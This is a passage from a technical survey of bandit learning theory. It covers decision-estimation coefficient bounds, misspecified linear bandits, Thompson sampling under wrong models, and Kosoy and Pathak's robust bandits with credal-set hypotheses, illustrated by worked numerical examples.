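for every γ above order √n. Their upper bound is of order max(n · dec_γ(Θ), γ log |Θ|), for the best choice of γ. For K arms, setting Kn/γ equal to γ gives γ = √(Kn), and the lower bound is again √(Kn). They also derived a test of whether a class is learnable at all. If Θ is convex and estimation is not too costly, some policy has worst-case regret below n^a for an a < 1 exactly when the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ.

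The upper and lower bounds did not match exactly. In the lower bound, the coefficient covers only environments whose best mean is not much higher than the reference's, and the bound holds with moderate probability rather than on average. Only the upper bound allows references that are averages of environments, and only the upper bound contains log |Θ|.

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed all of these differences except the last. They replace the credit for information by a strict limit:

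dec^c_ε(Θ, θ̂) = min_p max { Σ_k p_k Δ_k(θ) : Σ_k p_k H²(ν_k, ν̂_k) ≤ ε² }.

The opponent may now pick only environments that p barely separates from the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret is at least n times this constrained coefficient at ε = 1/√n, and at most n times the coefficient at ε = √(log |Θ|/n). The lower bound uses 1/√n because it is the largest ε at which two environments can still be hard to tell apart after n rounds. For K normal arms the coefficient is at least ε√(K/2), so the lower bound is again of order √(Kn).

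References outside Θ complicate the lower bound, because an algorithm need not have any regret guarantee there. To address this, the proof shows that any algorithm with worst-case regret R over Θ can be converted into one that also handles the extra reference, with regret of order R log n.

A strict limit can give a much smaller value than a credit. In the two-environment example, with the low environment as the reference, playing arm 1 with a probability just above ε²/0.268 puts the high environment over the limit, so the constrained coefficient is 0.93ε². The best bound the original coefficient gives on it is about 0.95ε. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, multiplying these by n gives 0.93 and 95. The simple likelihood-ratio policy for this class had a regret of about 5, so the constrained value is much closer to the achievable regret. The general theorems cannot confirm this because, as Foster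 and Rakhlin state them, the lower bound subtracts a term of order √n and the upper bound adds one. These bounds therefore give little information about classes where the regret is smaller than order √n.

Neither bound alone accounts for the remaining factor, which comes from estimation. Foster and colleagues compare two standard classes, ignoring factors logarithmic in n.

| Class | Lower bound | Upper bound | True order |
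|---|---|---|---|
| K unrelated arms | √(Kn) | √(Kn log K) | √(Kn) |
| Linear rewards, arms in a d-dimensional unit ball | √(dn) | d√n | d√n |

The estimation term in the upper bound is unnecessary for unrelated arms, but it is needed for linear rewards, where the lower bound omits it. With 100 dimensions, the lower bound for linear rewards is therefore too small by a factor of ten. No formula that uses the coefficient alone, in the way these bounds do, can be right for both classes, so the researchers conclude that a complete answer needs some further measure of complexity.

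### The worst case and the environment at hand

The 1,024 coins show how much worst-case theory can differ from the theory of Graves and Lai. Even without the revealing arm, the logarithmic term in their regret bound is zero in every environment of this class, because no other environment gives the best coin the same distribution. But finding the best coin takes on the order of ten million tosses, so the worst-case bound of 6,900 is the relevant one for a run of one million.

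Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, combine the two approaches. They seek an algorithm that reaches the Graves–Lai cost of the true environment, and they measure how much it must first explore to find out which arms to test. Their algorithm keeps two distributions over the arms: λ, which is meant to rule out the alternatives with the least regret, and ω, which is used for learning. It chooses the pair so that, for every environment in Θ, either λ is within a tolerance of its Graves–Lai optimum, or drawing arms from ω helps to separate that environment from the current estimate.

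As the estimates improve, the second case can arise in only a limited number of rounds. The regret from this learning scales with a quantity called the allocation-estimation coefficient. The logarithmic term still depends on the true environment, while the worst case over the class affects the regret from initial learning. Jun and Zhang's bound for finite classes has a similar form.

### Work on the remaining gap

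The most direct way to reduce the estimation term is to estimate only a summary of the environment, such as the mean rewards, and Foster and Rakhlin describe versions of E2D that do this. If a class combines 1,000 possible lists of means with 1,000 possible shapes of noise, estimating only the means reduces the term from log 1,000,000 = 13.8 to log 1,000 = 6.9. The disadvantage is that in classes where the noise itself is informative, as with the hidden digits, an algorithm that uses only the means cannot use that information.

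This approach matters most when each decision changes the situation for the next one, because a full model of such an environment can be very large. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) improves the estimation procedures for algorithms that avoid learning a full model. It still describes the trade-off between estimating and deciding as "largely unsolved", and Foster and Rakhlin also treat the gap as open.

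Other recent lower bounds concern how large the loss can be in rare bad runs. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) studies the level of loss that must be exceeded with a given probability δ in some environment, and its result depends explicitly on δ. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) continues this work. It builds on a framework by Chen and colleagues that unites the coefficient with older methods for proving that hypotheses are hard to tell apart, but it uses the older methods directly instead of the coefficient. These results extend the worst-case theory to rare bad runs, but they do not remove the estimation term from the upper bound.

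There has been more progress on speeding up the algorithm, which can be slow because it solves a min-max problem in every round. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) studies games in which the player sees some signal instead of the reward. It replaces the min-max problem with explicit formulas, using a form of inverse gap weighting for the easier games and a rule that explores in a set share of rounds for the harder ones.

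The same paper cites a 2022 result by Foster and others for opponents who may change the environment from round to round. The difficulty then depends on the coefficient of the class enlarged to include all averages of environments in Θ. In the two-environment example, an opponent who switches between the low and the high environment can give arm 1 any average reward from 1/4 to 3/4, including values within 1/√n of arm 2's reward of 1/2. This raises the worst-case regret from order log n to order √n.

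## When the true environment lies outside the assumed class (2017 to 2026)

The regret bound for E2D holds only if the true environment belongs to Θ, and most of the other upper bounds so far need the same assumption. If the assumption is false, the class is misspecified, as when KL-UCB is run with too small a variance or someone corrupts the rewards. The most studied case is a linear model that is only roughly right.

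Linear models let an algorithm learn about many arms at once. A shop with 1,000 products might describe each by 25 features, such as price and size, and assume that expected profit is a weighted sum of the features. It then has 25 weights to learn instead of 1,000 means. In symbols, arm k has a known list x_k of d features, and

μ_k = w · x_k + e_k, with |e_k| ≤ ε,

where w is the unknown list of weights, w · x_k is the weighted sum, and e_k is the arm's departure from the linear rule. The standard model has ε = 0.

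### One arm that breaks the rule

Suppose a linear model has a single feature, equal to 1 for arm 1 and 2 for arm 2, and the arms' true means are −0.4 and −0.2. Apart from noise, least squares gives the feature a negative weight however often the algorithm plays each arm. The model therefore predicts that arm 2 is twice as bad as arm 1, when it is really half as bad. An algorithm that chooses arms by these predictions settles on arm 1 and incurs regret of 0.2 in every round from then on.

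*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses the same two features to show that OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, can have regret proportional to n. OFUL's set of plausible weights is an ellipsoid.

They also prove that any algorithm with regret of order d√n in every exactly linear environment has regret proportional to n in some environment where only one arm departs from linearity. The proof uses about √n arms, one far better than the rest. The algorithm can play the inferior arms only about d√n times in total, so it plays at least one of them at most about d times on average, however large n is. The proof then raises that arm's mean until it is the best. By a change of measure, the probability that the algorithm still rarely plays this arm does not shrink as n grows. The departure from linearity is about as large as the original gap between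 the best arm and the rest, so the theorem does not cover small errors.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing the linear model first. Their algorithm plays d + 1 arms a fixed number of times each and uses d of them to predict the last. It then commits to OFUL if the prediction is accurate enough and to UCB if not. They tried it on web-search data from Yahoo, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. With 70 plays per test arm, the algorithm correctly rejected the linear model after 3,570 rounds of testing. With 10 plays per arm, it wrongly chose OFUL. A single exceptional arm will usually not be among those tested, so the regret bound contains a term βn, where β is the chance that the tested arms happen to look linear.

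### Why small errors grow with the number of features

Suppose a bandit problem has d = 100 features and 100 basic arms, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, plus a combined arm whose features all equal 0.1. A linear model predicts the combined arm's mean as 0.1 times the sum of the basic arms' means. If every basic arm's mean lies ε above the linear rule, the prediction is too high by 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, which is √d times the original error. Playing the basic arms more often does not reduce this error, because their deviations from the linear rule are not random noise that averages out.

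Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that errors of this kind can hide a good arm. In high dimensions, a huge number of feature vectors of length 1 can be almost at right angles to one another. With 11,053 features, there can be a million arms such that, for any one of them, some w makes w · x_k equal to 0.1 for that arm and between −0.01 and 0.01 for all the others. If that arm has mean 0.1 and the others have mean 0, the environment is within ε = 0.01 of a linear one. This holds for every arm, so the features don't help identify the good one. Even without noise, finding it takes half a million plays on average. In 250,000 rounds, the average regret is at least about 21,900, or nearly nine times ε per round.

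In general, this construction hides a gap of about ε√(d/(8 log K)) among K arms, where d is the number of features. The gap is large relative to ε only when there are many features. For the shop with 25 features and 1,000 products, it is just 0.67ε.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that the damage is never much worse than ε√d. Without noise, an algorithm can play at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen arms, fit the weights by least squares, and pick the arm with the highest prediction. That arm's mean is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For the shop with ε = 0.01, the algorithm tries at most 132 products and picks one within 0.16 of the best. Ordinary prediction problems have no such factor of √d because a model is judged by its average error on data like those it was fitted to, whereas a bandit algorithm picks the arm with the highest prediction, which is often where the model is most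 wrong.

With noisy rewards, their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it plays a well-chosen set of the remaining arms, fits the weights, discards arms whose predictions fall too far below the highest, and doubles the length of the next phase. It does not need to know ε. Its regret is at most a constant times

√(dn log(nK)) + εn√d log n,

which is optimal up to logarithmic factors when there are about as many arms as rounds. The last log n arises because each phase may discard the best remaining arm and keep one about ε√d worse. If ε is known, a wider margin prevents this.

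For the shop, leaving out constants and logarithms, the two terms compare as follows with the regret of a policy that ignores the features.

| Rounds | Learning the weights, √(dn) | Model error, εn√d | Total | Ignoring features, √(Kn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| 10⁵ | 1,581 | 5,000 | 6,581 | 10,000 |
| 10⁶ | 5,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | 31,623 |
| 10⁷ | 15,811 | 500,000 | 515,811 | 100,000 |

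The features help until about round 284,000. After that, the shop has a better guarantee if it treats the products as unrelated.

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could do as well without knowing ε in contextual problems, where the features change from round to round. Foster and others solved this in 2020 by reducing the problem to regression and using a master algorithm to combine copies of an algorithm tuned to different values of ε. Their regret is of order d√n + εn√d, up to logarithms. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) points out that all these bounds still grow in proportion to n.

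Such a bound can be useful even when the original problem is exactly linear. In *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2026) replace an unknown distribution of contexts with a sample from it. This turns a contextual problem into one with a fixed set of arms and a small model error that shrinks as the sample grows.

### Errors in proportion to the gap

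A uniform limit on the errors allows the model to be as wrong about the best arm as about the worst. For finding the best arm, accuracy matters most near the top. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, describes a condition that reflects this:

|e_k| ≤ cΔ_k, for some c below 1/2.

The best arm has a gap of zero, so the model's value for it must be exact. The model's value for any other arm is at most μ∗ − (1 − c)Δ_k, so the best arm still ranks first under the correct weights.

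The errors also shrink as the algorithm improves. Each play of arm k adds Δ_k to the regret and an error of at most cΔ_k to the data, so the total error is at most c times the regret R. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most S + aC when the total error is C. Then R ≤ S + acR, and if ac is below 1, R is at most S/(1 − ac). Model error then multiplies the regret bound by a constant instead of adding a loss in every round. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) credits Liu and others (2024) with connecting this condition to corrupted rewards.

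Krishnamurthy sketches a proof that optimistic algorithms, including versions that explore in phases, have logarithmic regret for every c below 1/2. This claim cannot hold for all of these algorithms when there are many features. In the example with 100 basic arms, let the correct weights all be 0.08, so the combined arm has mean 0.8. Let each basic arm have mean −0.1 instead of the 0.08 given by the model. The basic arms then have a gap of 0.9 and an error of 0.18, so c is 0.2. The phased algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues can begin by playing only the basic arms, which is the best design for estimating the weights. It then estimates every weight as about −0.1, predicts a mean of −1 for the combined arm, and permanently discards it, even though it is the best arm. In this example, the algorithm can fail this way whenever c is above 1/√d, so the error it can tolerate, as a share of the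 gap, must shrink as the number of features d grows.

### Beliefs that lock in or never settle

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze how Thompson sampling behaves over time when its models are misspecified, which regret bounds do not describe. Their simplest case has two arms, two candidate models and normal noise, and neither model has to be true. If the models recommend different arms, the outcome depends on which model is closer, in KL divergence, to the true reward distribution of each arm.

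Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm choosing between two prices. Suppose, for example, that both models assume demand falls by 1 when the price rises by 1. The high-demand model predicts sales of 12 − price, so the best price under it is 6. The low-demand model predicts 8 − price, so the best price is 4. In a steep market, true demand is 12.5 − 1.5 × price, and in a flat market it is 7.5 − 0.5 × price.

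| | Sales at price 4 | Sales at price 6 |
|---|---|---|
| High-demand model | 8 | 6 |
| Low-demand model | 4 | 2 |
| Steep market | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Flat market | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the steep market, sales at a price of 6 are closer to the prediction of the low-demand model, under which the best price is 4. Sales at 4 are closer to the prediction of the high-demand model, under which the best price is 6. Charging the best price under either model therefore produces evidence against that model. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-defeating and prove that the firm's belief never converges. It keeps moving between the models, with a stable long-run distribution. Here the evidence is equally strong at both prices, so the firm charges each half the time. A price of 4 earns 26 and a price of 6 earns 21, so the firm averages 2.5 less per period than if it always charged 4, however much data it collects.

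In the flat market, each price produces evidence for the model that led the firm to charge it. The firm's belief then converges to one of the two models, depending on chance early on. If it converges to the low-demand model, the firm charges 4 forever and loses 5 per period.

In the remaining case, one model fits better on both arms, and belief converges to that model. The average regret is then zero, as Dai and colleagues list it, only if that model also ranks the arms correctly. Suppose the true means are 0.5 and 0.4, one model predicts 1.0 and 0.9, and the other predicts 0.4 and 0.5. The second model is closer on both arms, so Thompson sampling converges to it, plays arm 2 and loses 0.1 per round.

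With more than two models, each recommended arm shifts the belief in a particular direction on average. Unless some mixture of these shifts cancels out, the probability of at least one model tends to zero, and the same test then applies to the remaining models. Even when the shifts can cancel, the balance may be unstable. Dai and colleagues give sufficient conditions for stability and show, under a mild symmetry assumption, that these conditions become harder to meet as the number of models grows. In a large class, the belief should therefore usually settle on one model or move among a few.

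### Hypotheses that leave part of the environment open

These failures come from models that make precise predictions and are wrong. Vanessa Kosoy proposed using less precise hypotheses, in a framework first called imprecise bandits and later robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as follows. A hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a closed convex set h(x) of probability distributions, called a credal set. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h∗ from a known class H. Then, in each of n rounds,

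1. the learner picks an arm x,
2. the adversary picks any distribution in h∗(x),
3. the learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

The value of an arm x is its lowest expected reward over all the distributions in h∗(x). Let V∗ be the highest value of any arm. The regret is nV∗ minus the learner's expected total reward. The learner is therefore compared with someone who knows h∗ but has to prepare for the worst distribution it allows.

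In an adapted version of the two-environment example, arm 2 still always gives a reward of 1/2, but the adversary may change arm 1's probability of giving a reward of 1 in every round. The adversary must keep this probability at or above 1/4 under the low hypothesis and at or above 3/4 under the high one, so V∗ is 1/2 under the low hypothesis and 3/4 under the high one. A learner can never confirm the high hypothesis, because the adversary may behave in exactly the same way under the low one. But when it does, arm 1 is a good choice under either hypothesis, so the learner doesn't need to know which one holds.

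So the learner can play arm 1 until its total reward after t plays falls below 3t/4 − √(t log n), then switch permanently to arm 2. Under the high hypothesis, the probability of ever switching is at most 1/n by Hoeffding's inequality (in its version for dependent rewards), and the regret is at most 1/4. Under the low hypothesis, the total reward up to the switch is high enough to keep the regret to at most log n + 1/2, which is about 9.7 for n = 10,000.

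The usual benchmark for adversarial rewards, the best fixed arm or policy on the rewards that actually occur, can be much more demanding than the robust one. Suppose that, under the low hypothesis, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 for the first 37 rounds and with probability 0.9 afterwards. The learner above switches to arm 2 at about that point and earns about 4,990 in 10,000 rounds. This is about 9 less than nV∗ = 5,000, so its regret in Kosoy's sense is tiny. Always playing arm 1 would have earned about 8,980. Missing this improvement in arm 1 adds no regret in Kosoy's sense because the robust benchmark stays at nV∗.

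With finitely many arms, an algorithm can meet the stronger standard of competing with the best fixed arm. That arm earns at least V∗ per round on average, so Exp3 also keeps the robust regret to order √n, up to factors involving the number of arms. The weaker benchmark allowed logarithmic regret in the example, but it matters more with infinitely many arms or policies, because competing with the best of them is impossible in general.

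Kosoy and Pathak's motive is AI alignment. An AI system that acts among people and other AI systems as complex as itself cannot have an exact model of its environment in its hypothesis class. Kosoy and Pathak regard efficient learning in such cases as a small step towards keeping AI systems aligned with their users.

### An ellipsoid of outcomes seen so far

Kosoy and Pathak study a linear class. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, possibly of a different dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Under each hypothesis, the average outcome y for arm x must satisfy a set of linear equations Cy + Bx + d = 0, with unknown coefficients. The adversary can choose outcomes in any way that satisfies these equations.

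For instance, let each arm be a number x between −1 and 1, and each outcome a point (y₁, y₂) in the unit disc, with reward y₂. The true hypothesis is that y₁ averages x/2, but the learner does not know the factor 1/2. Given x, the adversary can choose any average outcome on the vertical chord y₁ = x/2. The worst choice for the learner is the chord's lower end, where the average reward is −√(1 − x²/4). The best arms are therefore x = 1 and x = −1, which have the shortest chords, and V∗ is about −0.866.

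The learner has to learn only about the harm that the adversary actually does, so it does not have to discover all the equations. For example, if the adversary always keeps y₂ at 0, the learner never finds out that y₂ could be lower, but it earns 0 per round, which is more than V∗.

The first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of combinations (1, x, y) that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts very small. The run consists of blocks of m rounds, and in each block the algorithm

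1. picks an arm with no outcome inside the ellipsoid, if there is one, and otherwise the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid gives the highest reward,
2. plays this arm m times and averages the outcomes,
3. enlarges the ellipsoid if the average lies outside it.

This is a form of optimism, since a small ellipsoid contains few bad outcomes. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are at most order log m enlargements. The regret in a block with an enlargement can be of order m. In any other block, the algorithm had already allowed for the average outcome, and noise causes regret of order 1/√m per round. The total regret is therefore of order m log m + n/√m. Setting m = n^(2/3) gives regret of order n^(2/3), up to logarithms.

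The equations must also satisfy a transversality condition, which keeps the solutions from being nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Let K(x) be the set of average outcomes allowed for arm x. There must be a constant S > 0 such that every point p that solves the equations but lies outside the ball satisfies

distance from p to the ball ≥ S × distance from p to K(x).

In the disc example, a chord at distance 0.5 from the centre has S = 0.866. If the learner misplaces the chord by 0.005, its estimate of the worst reward changes by 0.003. At distance 0.99, S is 0.14, and the same mistake changes the estimate by 0.041. When the chord is nearly tangent, a small error in the equations can therefore cause the learner to miss a large loss. The main term in the regret bound for the improved algorithm below contains the factor (1 + 1/S)², which is 14 times as large at distance 0.99 as at 0.5.

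### From n^(2/3) to √n

A fixed block length wastes rounds when the outcomes soon turn out to be far outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm ends such blocks early. Let p(x, y) be at most 1 inside the ellipsoid and grow with the square of the distance from its centre. In place of a hard boundary, the algorithm puts a price λ on unfamiliar outcomes and picks the arm with the highest score

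min over y of { r(x, y) + λp(x, y) }.

With high probability, any outcome y of any arm x gives a reward at most c√p(x, y) below the arm's value, where c grows only slowly with n. Since c√p is never more than λp + c²/(4λ), the arm with the highest score satisfies

V∗ − r(x, y) ≤ λp(x, y) + c²/(4λ)

for every outcome y. The algorithm can compute λp from what it sees. It ends the block after m rounds, once m times p for the average outcome reaches 1, and then enlarges the ellipsoid. Very unfamiliar outcomes end a block almost at once, and familiar ones let it continue. The first term therefore costs at most 4λ per block, and there are only of order log n blocks. The other term costs c²/(4λ) per round. With λ = √n, the regret is of order √n up to logarithms. This is the best possible order, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

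The constants are very large. In the disc example, no policy can lose more than 0.134 per round, so the explicit bound is uninformative until it falls below 0.134n, which happens only when n is about 10¹⁴.

Kosoy had already shown that regret of order √n is possible for a wider class, but gave no efficient way to compute the learner's choices. Finding the arm with the highest score is a max-min problem. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic optimization problem with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

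### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Efficient learning depends on the round shape of both sets. Suppose instead that the arms fill a cube, and that each arm assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every point in a network of linked points. The outcome has one coordinate for each link, which the hypothesis fixes at a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at the link's two ends, and one free coordinate, which is the reward. As in the disc example, the adversary can vary the reward less when the fixed coordinates are large. The best arm therefore assigns 1 to some points and −1 to the others so that as many links as possible join opposite signs. Finding this arm is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.

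Kosoy and Pathak prove the same when the outcomes fill a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) and the arms still fill a ball. The result also holds when both sets are balls but the coefficients C may depend on the arm. An efficient learner for any of these cases would give an efficient, possibly randomised, algorithm for every problem in NP.

Learning can be computationally hard even when choosing the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy. In the paper's example, the hypothesis is a hidden set of k points, and an arm is the learner's guess at such a set. The adversary shows the same network in every round, which it may do if all pairs in the hidden set are linked. The reward is the share of pairs in the guessed set that are linked, and V∗ is 1. A learner with low regret must then find k points that are all linked to one another, which is the NP-hard CLIQUE problem. The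 network may contain several such sets, and the learner never finds out which one the adversary picked.

### How much a hypothesis should leave open

Robust bandits still require the class H to contain a hypothesis that is true of the environment. Wider credal sets make this requirement easier to meet but lower V∗. In the extreme case, where every distribution is possible for every arm, V∗ is the lowest reward that the best arm could give, so low regret may guarantee very little reward. The framework has no rule for choosing the width.

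It also doesn't remove the difficulty with approximately linear rewards. Suppose the hypothesis is that each arm's mean lies within ε of w · x_k. In the example with a million arms, the hidden arm's value is then at least 0.09, and the adversary can make every other arm's reward 0. Finding the hidden arm still takes half a million plays on average, and the regret until then is 0.09 per round instead of 0.1. The linear class of Kosoy and Pathak avoids such cases because its hypotheses are exact equations about averages of outcomes that the learner can see, whereas here each hypothesis only confines the average reward to an interval.
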